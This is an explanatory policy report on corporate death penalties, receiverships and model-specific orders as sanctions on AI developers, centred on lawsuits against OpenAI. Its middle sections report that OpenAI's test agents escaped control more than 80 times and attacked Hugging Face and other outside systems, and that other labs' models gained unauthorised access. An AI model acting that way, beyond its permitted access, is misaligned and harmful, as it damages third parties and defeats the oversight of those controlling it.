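# Dissolving, restructuring or barring AI developers as a penalty: does it work?

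## What it means to dissolve, restructure or bar a company

Dissolution, forced restructuring and bars on doing business are among the most severe penalties a state can impose on a company. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and commit crimes. The state that created it can also dissolve it, but its staff and their knowledge remain. If the company developed artificial intelligence (AI), its trained models may remain too. The question for AI policy is whether such penalties would prevent misconduct when much of what made a developer capable could move to another organisation. No government has yet dissolved a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability) as a penalty. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other fields, including auditing, banking, public procurement and economic sanctions.

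### The penalties

Dissolution ends a company's legal existence, here by order of a court or government as a punishment. It is often called the "corporate death penalty". In a forced restructuring, the company survives, but the state changes its ownership, management, structure or permitted size. In a receivership, a court-appointed manager controls the company while it keeps operating, sometimes to preserve it and sometimes to prepare it for sale or closure. A bar excludes a company or person from a market, an activity or government contracts; exclusion from government contracts is called debarment. Bars on people often accompany penalties on firms. Peltz and Sisak (2025), in *Appeals court throws out massive civil fraud penalty against President Donald Trump*, reported that a New York appeals court threw out the fine in the civil fraud case against Trump but left him and his two eldest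 sons banned from corporate leadership for a few years.

Two narrower measures also matter. A deferred prosecution agreement is a settlement in which prosecutors hold back charges, or later drop them, if the company pays and reforms. Prosecutors often use these agreements to impose a restructuring. A model deletion order requires a company to destroy AI models it built with unlawfully obtained data.

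Usually, though, states fine the company and prosecute individuals. A company cannot go to prison, as Ramirez points out in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2005), and its officers go only if prosecutors can prove personal misconduct beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard when the harm came from the combined acts of many people. Fines can become a cost of doing business, as Noonan argues from BP's record in *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty* (2012). After an explosion killed fifteen people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP paid a $50 million fine, and regulators later assessed $87 million more for safety violations. It also paid $20 million over pipeline spills in Alaska and more than $300 million for cornering a propane market. Then in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers. The fines did not stop the offending,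 but one company's record cannot show whether a threat of closure would have worked better.

A large enough fine can amount to dissolving a company. US sentencing guidelines provide for a fine that takes all the assets of an organisation "operated primarily for a criminal purpose or primarily by criminal means". *Corporate Incapacitation* (Diamantis, 2019) treats this fine as a corporate death penalty.

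### How a US court dissolves a company

Most American companies are created under state rather than federal law, and the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, usually brings the suit to dissolve one. According to Noonan, all fifty states have laws for this purpose. These laws descend from *quo warranto* ("by what authority"), an old legal action that forces a body to justify the powers it exercises.

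Delaware matters most, because so many large companies incorporate there. Under section 284 of the state's General Corporation Law, the attorney general files a complaint in the Court of Chancery, which handles company disputes. The court may then revoke the company's charter, its founding document, for "abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers, privileges or franchises".

California's equivalent, section 1801 of the California Corporations Code, has four grounds:

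- a serious offence against the statutes that regulate corporations;
- fraudulent abuse or usurpation of corporate privileges or powers;
- a breach of any law that makes forfeiture of corporate existence a consequence;
- five years of unpaid corporate tax.

A developer that broke an AI safety law might not meet any of these conditions unless the legislature had written forfeiture into that law. If the company could correct the fault itself, the attorney general must first give it 30 days' notice to begin doing so. The court may also order something less than dissolution. It can appoint a receiver while the case is pending, but section 1803 ties that power to harm to the corporation and its shareholders and does not mention harm to the public. An opinion of the California Attorney General confirms that the older *quo warranto* action remains available alongside section 1801.

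Courts read this broad wording narrowly. In 2022 a New York judge dismissed the state's claim to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, although the complaint described executives diverting millions of dollars for their own benefit. *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022), a post on the law blog New York Business Divorce, explains that the precedents required a "grave, substantial and continuing abuse" that involved a public right and not only a private one. The main victims in this case were the NRA and its members, and the court could deal with the executives directly. An AI developer whose systems endangered outsiders would come closer to the public harm that the judge found missing, but its lawyers would still argue that a narrower order was enough.

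If the state wins a dissolution case in California, the company must stop trading except as needed for an orderly closure. Section 1805 also lets it continue business for as long as the board thinks necessary to preserve its going-concern value until a sale. The board runs the process under court supervision, unless the court finds good cause to appoint someone else. A buyer can therefore take over the whole business even though the company that owned it ceases to exist.

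Under Delaware law, a dissolved corporation continues to exist for three years, or longer if the court orders it, to finish lawsuits, sell property and settle debts, but it may not carry on its business. The court can put trustees or receivers in charge. Customers and suppliers with unfinished contracts become claimants, and the company may offer them security for sums that could fall due later. Creditors are paid first, and stockholders receive whatever is left. The Delaware Code sections on winding up contain no rule about where employees may work next.

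As written, these rules would let a receiver sell an AI developer's models to the highest bidder and give the surplus to its investors, so dissolution does not amount to confiscation. When the Court of Chancery revokes a charter, it can make any order about the assets that it finds just and equitable, but someone would have to ask for an order keeping the models out of circulation.

### The Backpage companies

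The recent case that lawyers cite most often concerns Backpage, a classified-advertising website that became notorious for sex trafficking. Delaware's attorney general could not at first use the state's revocation power against it, because that power covered only corporations and the four entities behind the site were limited liability companies (LLCs). Backpage kept its "good standing" in Delaware by paying a $300 annual tax, the Associated Press (2018) reported, and WHYY's *Court orders Backpage.com to give up LLC formations in Delaware* adds that the company could renew its registration despite a federal indictment of its executives.

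A July 2018 law, set out in the Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2021), extended the power to LLCs. The attorney general filed against Backpage in November 2018, and the court entered judgment by consent in June 2019. By then federal authorities had shut the site, and the companies had pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit their assets. The cancellation would not take effect until 31 days after the related federal criminal cases ended. Federal prosecutors had asked for the delay so that those cases and third parties' claims could finish first, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019).

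Criminal prosecution and the closure of the website stopped Backpage, and dissolution then removed its companies from the register. In September 2019 the state sought to dissolve fifteen more entities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations* (2019) describes entities used by people who had already pleaded guilty, such as Paul Manafort and Michael Cohen, and companies already on federal sanctions lists. None resembled a large operating business with thousands of staff.

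### How rare the remedy is

The best count of court-ordered dissolutions comes from New York. *If Trump's real estate empire is 'dissolved' under New York anti-fraud law* (Condon, 2024) describes an Associated Press review of nearly 150 reported cases under the state's anti-fraud statute since 1956. Courts had imposed dissolution only about a dozen times, nearly always as a last resort to stop an ongoing fraud, and typically against small outfits such as a phony psychologist, a fake lawyer, and a charity that spent its donations on its directors. The true number may be higher, because some cases settle or never reach the legal databases. In 2011, a judge declined to close a river-rafting company that had repeatedly used unlicensed guides or none at all, and whose customer had drowned. The judge asked for a $50,000 bond instead, and the same family was still running the business under a different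 name in 2024.

Trump's companies came close to being dissolved. In September 2023 a judge ordered the cancellation of their business certificates and told the parties to recommend receivers to manage the dissolution, but an appeals court stayed the cancellation (New York State Bar Association, 2025). In February 2024 the trial court decided that dissolution was inappropriate because it saw little risk of future fraud, according to H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a legal casebook. Older courts sometimes went further, and an Illinois medical school lost its charter in 1899 for selling degrees at $25 each, according to a later edition of the casebook.

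Noonan argues that such cases are rare because attorneys general have little reason to bring them. The harm usually falls in other states, while the company pays taxes and employs lobbyists at home and can reincorporate in a friendlier state. Delaware alone was collecting more than $750 million a year from corporate licences when Noonan wrote. During the New York suit, the NRA tried to leave the state by filing for bankruptcy in Texas, as part of what it called a plan to "dump New York". A federal court dismissed the filing, ruling that it was made in bad faith.

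### Companies formed elsewhere

A state can generally dissolve only companies formed under its own law. Ladig and Gay (2015) defend that rule in *Judicial Dissolution*, arguing that dissolution undoes an act of the state that granted the charter and that other states keep every lesser power to protect their residents. Their firm had acted in the dispute that prompted the article, but most of the courts they cite agree with them. Pennsylvania's courts are the exception, having long held that they may dissolve an entity formed elsewhere if all the relevant parties live in Pennsylvania.

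Other states can bar a company from doing business within their borders. In New Hampshire, under rules published by the New Hampshire General Court, an out-of-state corporation loses its authority to do business on the date shown on its revocation certificate, and can apply for reinstatement by submitting a form and the fees it owes. This division of powers matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware. California can sue them, restrain them and perhaps bar them from its market, but it can't dissolve them under Section 1801, which covers domestic corporations.

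The United Kingdom has a broader power, called winding-up in the public interest. Under section 124A of the Insolvency Act 1986, a government minister may petition the court after an official investigation, and the court may close the company if it thinks that just and equitable. A liquidator then sells the assets and pays the creditors. The company does not have to be insolvent, and no one has to have been convicted. British courts can also wind up a foreign company that has a sufficient connection to the UK, though the company continues to exist in its home country. Separate legislation lets the courts disqualify directors for up to fifteen years.

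### Deterrence and incapacitation

Closing a company might prevent misconduct through deterrence, by making the punished party (specific deterrence) or others (general deterrence) fear the penalty. It might also work through incapacitation, which removes the party's ability to offend even if it still wants to. Diamantis takes this distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and adds a test of the authorities' motive, which is whether they would still impose the restraint if they had already achieved their other aims. A ban of a few years makes more sense as deterrence, retribution or time for reform than as incapacitation, because a dangerous company does not become safe on a fixed date.

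Legal scholars disagree about how much weight incapacitation deserves. Thomas (2019) argues in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations* that courts should treat it as a core reason for punishing companies, since a plain prohibition is easier to impose and monitor than a complex programme of internal reform. Diamantis replies that this ease is a reason for caution. He argues that incapacitation harms employees, shareholders and customers, while reform keeps the productive parts of a firm alive. He makes an exception for firms so corrupt that neither threats nor reform can change them.

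Diamantis also calls the deterrent effect of corporate death penalties "beyond dispute" because companies regard them as the sanctions to avoid, but that does not prove that they deter misconduct. Companies' eagerness to settle once prosecutors arrive shows that managers fear closure, not that they behaved better beforehand. Diamantis himself cites evidence that the chance of detection influences offenders more than the severity of the sanction, and a penalty that courts almost never impose is a weak threat unless something makes it more likely.

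Dissolving a company incapacitates it, but the people who ran it can still act. Noonan would therefore bar culpable officers and directors from re-forming the company. Ramirez proposes dissolution after three offences, with a trustee to separate the business from its management and protect innocent shareholders and employees. That remedy suits a sound business with bad managers, but it suits an AI developer less well if the danger lies in the models, because a trustee who protects the value of the business would protect the models too.

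### What can survive, and what to ask of each case

A successor organisation is a body, new or existing, that takes over the staff, assets or work of one that a state has closed or barred. From an AI developer it could draw on six things:

- Staff, who can take new jobs singly or as a team.
- Know-how, including methods and the memory of failed experiments, most of which travels with the staff.
- Weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has a copy, and suitable computers, can run it.
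- Computing capacity. A liquidator can sell the chips that a company owned, and a cloud provider can rent the same machines to the next tenant.
- Customers, who still need a supplier.
- Investors, who may have money to put into a new venture, including any surplus from the old one.

Some parts of an AI developer are easier to move to a successor than others. Copying weights takes far less time than building a data centre, and a team may split up even if every member finds a new job. The recovery share is the fraction of the old organisation's value or capability that its owners or staff regain through a successor. It can differ between owners and staff, since investors may lose everything while engineers continue their work elsewhere.

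Four questions apply to every case, whether the target was a company or a state:

1. Did the conduct stop, and was it the penalty that stopped it?
2. How much of the organisation reappeared, and where?
3. Did others change their behaviour because of what they saw?
4. Who else paid, among employees, customers, creditors and the public?

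## OpenAI after its agents' attacks in 2026: the penalties sought and proposed

OpenAI has come closer than any other frontier developer to facing these penalties. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is a system that uses a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several other incidents that came to light later, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

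### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls the group. OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it watched its experiments.

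The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that most other state suits against OpenAI treat its customers as the victims, while the victims in Bonta's suit are the owners of the attacked systems and the public at large. The NRA case lacked this kind of public harm.

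Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Rijo points out that the complaint describes only some of the 80-plus incidents as attacks on outsiders. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

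No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *Update* (2026), from Not For Private Gain, a group of OpenAI's critics, partly supports his point about other labs. It reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

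Bonta asks the court for six things, which Vinyas lists:

- an injunction against the practices that amount to unfair competition;
- an order to abate the nuisance, meaning to fix whatever is causing it;
- restitution of money or property that OpenAI gained unlawfully;
- disgorgement, or surrender, of the profits from those practices;
- a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant;
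- legal fees.

None of these would dissolve OpenAI or change its ownership or management. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. If it counted each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Disgorgement could cost more, but Bonta would have to show which profits came from careless testing, which would be hard because OpenAI doesn't sell its tests.

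The injunction could matter more than the money. A judge could require outside monitoring or forbid certain experiments until OpenAI had proved its safeguards. The Unfair Competition Law also allows a remedy that is not on Bonta's list. Under section 17203 of the California Business and Professions Code, a court can appoint a receiver where that is necessary to prevent unfair competition, and this power is not limited to companies formed in California. Bonta cannot dissolve a Delaware corporation, but he could ask for a receiver under the statute he has already invoked. He would need to persuade the judge that an ordinary injunction would fail, and the alleged stonewalling would be his best evidence.

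### How states have usually responded to AI harms

Other states have also relied on investigations and civil suits. In June 2026 Florida sued five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. It sought damages, disgorgement, court orders and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. On 14 October eight more states filed suits that shared lawyers and long identical passages. These suits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, including children and people who received dangerous medical advice. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, observe that many of the claims resemble those Meta had settled in August, and count five private complaints against OpenAI in the same week.

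After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's AI safety law, SB 53, lets the state fine developers that break their own published safety frameworks. US regulators have also issued a few model deletion orders.

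Governments have also restricted products temporarily. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had changed its privacy notices and controls. The order worked quickly because OpenAI could meet the authority's demands with modest changes to its website. Making agents reliably controllable is a research problem, so a similar order after the July attack might have lasted much longer or been lifted before the problem was solved.

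It is too early to judge whether the 2026 suits deter anyone. Before California sued, OpenAI had announced more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It may have feared lawsuits, but it also had commercial reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies, and the agents had broken into its own research systems.

### The commitments of October 2025

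Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, already had some control over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even if the nonprofit is incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI therefore wanted both officials' agreement before its recapitalisation, which reorganised the ownership and control of its for-profit business.

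Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business. After the two attorneys general intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation received about 26 percent of the business, then worth $130 billion, as San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported. OpenAI gave its commitments to California in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings obtained similar ones. The main ones are:

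- The Foundation's board appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
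- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, and within a year at least one more director must do the same.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
- The PBC must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

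Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing. The memorandum sets no fines and no automatic consequence for a breach, so Bonta would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises. If he objected to a sale or a change of mission, he would have the three-week notice period to negotiate or go to court, but he could not veto the move himself.

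Bonta may have more leverage from the condition attached to his promise not to object to the recapitalisation. He made that promise on the basis that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had withheld something important, he could argue that he was free to challenge the whole transaction. A court would then have to decide how to treat investors who had relied on the new structure, and it might prefer imposing new conditions to unwinding the deal.

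Bonta's November suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law rather than on a breach of the memorandum. That law provides civil penalties, which the memorandum does not, and Bonta can use it without proving that anyone broke a governance promise. The complaint mentions the Foundation's duty to oversee safety, but Rijo notes that it does not distinguish the Foundation's actions from the PBC's.

The commitments had been in force for about nine months when OpenAI disclosed the attack. Not For Private Gain found some evidence that the commitments had an effect. Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and ten months after the deal OpenAI had not named the second director who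 would sit only on the Foundation's board. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from the test environment.

The design also had a gap. The committee oversees both development and deployment, but the strongest power the agreement specifies is to stop a release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released.

The recapitalisation is the closest thing so far to a forced restructuring of a frontier developer, although the attorneys general imposed it as a condition of approval, not as a punishment. They succeeded because OpenAI needed their approval. When OpenAI needs nothing from them, the states have to litigate. They may have leverage again when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it is reportedly planning to do in 2027 or sooner. If that sale reduced the Foundation's control, OpenAI would have to notify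 Bonta.

### Earlier attempts to dissolve or unwind OpenAI

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had asked for the OpenAI nonprofit to be dissolved and the value of its assets paid to independent charities under the attorney general's supervision. It argued that the nonprofit had been little more than a rubber stamp since at least November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then reversed itself after most of the staff threatened to leave.

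This proposal addressed a misuse of charitable assets and would have done little about dangerous models. The for-profit business would have kept its staff, weights and computers but lost the only body with a legal duty to put the mission first. Public Citizen answered that the nonprofit provided no real oversight anyway. Kolter's later testimony about the delayed models is some evidence against that, but it concerns a structure that the attorneys general had by then strengthened.

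In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that OpenAI had failed to keep those assets for their charitable purpose. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the petition, saying it rested on "serious misconceptions". Bonta then negotiated conditions instead of blocking the deal.

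Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival AI company, asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. The judge refused it in March 2025. Law360's list of filings in the case shows that California's attorney general moved to dismiss and that Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, filed a friend-of-the-court brief. The case went to trial, but in September 2026 OpenAI still had the structure the attorneys general had approved.

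The trial may still affect what they do next. In a statement published by the Economic Security Project, a coalition argues that the evidence suggests OpenAI withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval. If that is right, the condition about complete information would apply. But the coalition opposed the deal from the start, and Bonta has not publicly adopted its argument.

### A corporate death penalty for building superintelligence

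The most severe proposal in Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their proposal, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Companies that violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause would face "the corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

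The bill targets a different kind of misconduct from Bonta's suit. It would close a company for building something forbidden, whatever happened afterwards. During the pause, a developer could face closure for a large training run that harmed no one, while a company that trained within the rules and then lost control of its agents might avoid it. This kind of rule is easier to enforce than a duty to be careful, because inspectors can look for large training runs without judging how good a company's safeguards are.

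Two other provisions cover a closed company's models and staff. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so that a liquidator could not sell its weights. The prison terms would apply to people who carried on the same work at a new company. The sponsors also want export controls and international agreements to stop development abroad, though a US court can't impose either on another country.

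One objection is that the sponsors' definition of superintelligence is vague. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier models already match skilled people at many kinds of work. A developer could not be sure whether a new model met the definition until after training and testing it, and by then the developer might have committed the offence. The agency could reduce the problem by setting thresholds in advance, for example for the amount of computation used in training.

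Another difficulty is how a federal penalty would end a company that a state created. The sponsors' summary does not explain who would order the dissolution, who would run the company in the meantime, or what would happen to customers and creditors. Congress could let federal courts wind up an AI developer, or require advanced developers to hold a revocable federal charter, like the one Noonan proposed for large corporations. Without a mechanism of this kind, prosecutors would probably rely on fines and prison sentences.

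Judges and officials might also hesitate to use the penalty on a company that hundreds of millions of people rely on, as courts have with much smaller businesses. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the bill has little time left to pass before its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its chances may be better in the next Congress, which Democrats won control of in the November midterm elections. Democrats have stressed the need to regulate AI, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

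### A temporary shutdown or receivership

In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, suggested the less permanent remedy of a temporary shutdown, and perhaps a receivership. The shutdown would give investigators time to learn what had gone wrong before the company ran more experiments, and would leave the business intact if they were satisfied.

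The main objection to a full shutdown is that it would stop far more than the dangerous activity. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to California's complaint, and the July attack came from experimental models in a research environment. A narrower order could halt training and testing while the public service kept running. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI itself paused some training and evaluation as its next model, Astra, approached a critical level of hacking ability, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The main argument for a state order is therefore that someone other than the company should decide when to stop and resume.

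A receiver would be in charge of the company and so, unlike an outside regulator, could read its incident reports and question its staff directly. This would get round the stonewalling that Bonta alleges. But few people outside the frontier laboratories know how to run one safely, and a receiver who relied on the existing managers for advice might change little. Staff could also resign in protest, as they threatened to in 2023, taking with them the knowledge needed to contain the models.

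A receiver trying to preserve OpenAI's value would also have reason to keep training stronger models. A court that wanted safety to come first would have to write that into its order and give the receiver power to stop experiments even when doing so loses money. The 2025 commitments already require OpenAI's directors to put the mission ahead of stockholders' interests on safety issues, so a judge could order the receiver to apply the same standard.

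### Orders aimed at models instead of companies

Governments can also restrict a particular model or training run and leave the company in business. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, so this power would have been a poor fit for the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. A recall also cannot retrieve weights that others have already downloaded.

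Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has proposed two versions of a government power to block dangerous AI development. Under a draft bill that the company circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that test, because the known damage was limited. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", arguing that the government should be able to block risky training. That power could have applied while OpenAI's models were still in training, but officials would have had to recognise the danger from signs that OpenAI's own staff misread.

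Some of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI have asked for something similar. Vinyas found that the other states' requests range from disclosure of incidents to a halt on evaluating or developing new models until third parties have verified that safeguards are adequate. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, went further and asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying any new models. An order against all five would make it harder for work halted at one company to resume at another, although staff could still move to a smaller developer or abroad.

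The nonprofits may struggle to get that far. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, and these four argue that they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Even if the plaintiffs meet that requirement, a single trial judge would have to be willing to freeze most of the American frontier AI industry while Congress is still debating whether to regulate it.

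Orders against models do less damage to employees and customers than closure, so courts and regulators should find them easier to impose. But they work only if officials learn about a problem in time to act. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the system and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. An official with the power to halt the tests would have needed to hear about those events within days, but OpenAI did not disclose the attack until 21 July.

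## When the threat of closure should deter, worked through with numbers

In *Crime and punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a choice in which people weigh possible gains against possible losses. The state can deter crime by spending more on police and courts, which raises the chance of conviction, or by making the punishment heavier. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 deters as well as a 10 percent chance of losing $100.

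On this account, the threat of closure should deter a company's owners when:

p × q × V × (1 − r) > g

- p is the chance that the authorities catch the company.
- q is the chance that a court then orders closure.
- V is the value of the owners' stake.
- r is the recovery share, here the fraction of V that the owners get back through a sale or a successor organisation.
- g is what the company gains by cutting corners.

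The left side is the owners' expected loss from closure. It excludes fines, lawsuits and lost customers, which deter whether or not the state can close the company.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can save $2 billion by skipping safety work, and the authorities have a 10 percent chance of finding out. If closure always followed and the owners recovered nothing, their expected loss would be $10 billion, five times the gain. The expected loss falls to $2 billion, equal to the gain, if courts close only one in five of the companies caught, or if closure is certain but the owners recover 80 percent of their stake. It also falls to $2 billion if courts close half of the companies caught and the owners recover 60 percent.

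| Chance of closure once caught (q) | Owners recover nothing | Owners recover half | Owners recover 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10bn | $5bn | $2bn |
| 50% | $5bn | $2.5bn | $1bn |
| 20% | $2bn | $1bn | $0.4bn |
| 8% | $0.8bn | $0.4bn | $0.16bn |

Only four of the twelve combinations exceed the $2 billion gain. The bottom row uses the rate from the Associated Press's review of New York cases, whose targets were mostly tiny. The rate for a large AI developer is probably lower still, unless a legislature made closure a penalty under an AI law.

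The chance of detection, p, is harder to estimate. Noonan notes that federal courts sentenced only 177 organisations in 2009, out of almost six million American firms. But an older study found that federal agencies began civil or criminal action against more than 60 percent of the 580 largest corporations in 1975 or 1976. We can't calculate p from either figure, because nobody knows how many firms broke the law.

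A more valuable company has more to lose, so the threat of closure should deter it more. OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation implied a value of about $500 billion. At that value, with a 10 percent chance of detection, a 4 percent chance of closure after detection would be enough to offset a $2 billion saving from cutting corners. But more valuable companies also tend to have more to gain. If cutting corners raised a developer's value by more than a tenth, a 10 percent chance of detection could not deter the developer, however large it was, even if closure were certain to follow detection and the owners recovered nothing.

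A large enough fine could deter owners as much as the threat of closure does. If courts fined the developer $20 billion every time the authorities caught it, the owners would lose as much on average as they would if courts closed the company in one case out of five. Any extra deterrence from closure has to come from its effect on the people who run the company and work there.

### Managers and engineers

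Noonan's argument is mainly about managers. Fines come out of shareholders' money and usually leave the same officers and directors in charge, and shareholders may lack the power or incentive to replace them. If the company closed, managers would lose their own income and prestige. This is a good reason to think managers fear closure more than fines, but it is a weaker one if they can expect similar jobs elsewhere.

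The threat of closure can have almost no deterrent effect on an engineer in a field short of skilled people. In another invented example, an engineer earns $1 million a year and will get a $50,000 bonus if a model ships on time. After a closure, the engineer would need three months to find a job at equal pay, losing $250,000. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a 20 percent chance of closure after that, the expected loss is $5,000, a tenth of the bonus. If the engineer also held $2 million in shares that no new employer would replace, the expected loss would be $45,000, still less than the bonus.

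A personal penalty changes the result. If closure always came with a five-year bar on working in AI, the expected loss of pay would be $100,000, less whatever the engineer could earn in another field.

Even these figures overstate how well the threat of closure deters, because closure affects every employee regardless of what each of them did. An engineer who refuses to skip a test gives up the whole bonus, and perhaps the job, but removes only a small part of the risk if colleagues carry on as before. The individual penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill avoid this problem because a prison sentence depends on the person's own conduct.

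### Where the calculation breaks down

A company cannot lose more than it has. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem for "judgment-proof" parties, meaning people or firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose an AI accident would do $1 trillion of damage, and a $3 billion precaution would lower its probability by one percentage point. The precaution saves the public $10 billion on average, so it is worth buying. But owners with $100 billion at stake save at most $1 billion on average, so they don't buy it, even if they are certain to lose everything after an accident. The threat of closure doesn't solve this, because closure can only take the same $100 billion. The usual solutions are safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt, and requirements to hold insurance or capital.

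The cap also matters when detection is unlikely. Noonan draws on the law professor John Coffee, who in 1981 described a "deterrence trap" in which the fine needed to deter a company grows as the chance of conviction shrinks, until it exceeds everything the company owns. If the authorities had a 1 percent chance of catching the developer in the example, the fine would have to reach $200 billion, twice what the company is worth.

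Judges may stop well short of that limit. Coffee also pointed out that heavy corporate penalties hurt innocent people, such as workers and customers, and Noonan concedes that prosecutors and judges "may be rightly reluctant" to close facilities. Companies therefore have less reason to expect closure when it would hurt more bystanders. A developer could deliberately lower q by making hospitals or government departments depend on its models.

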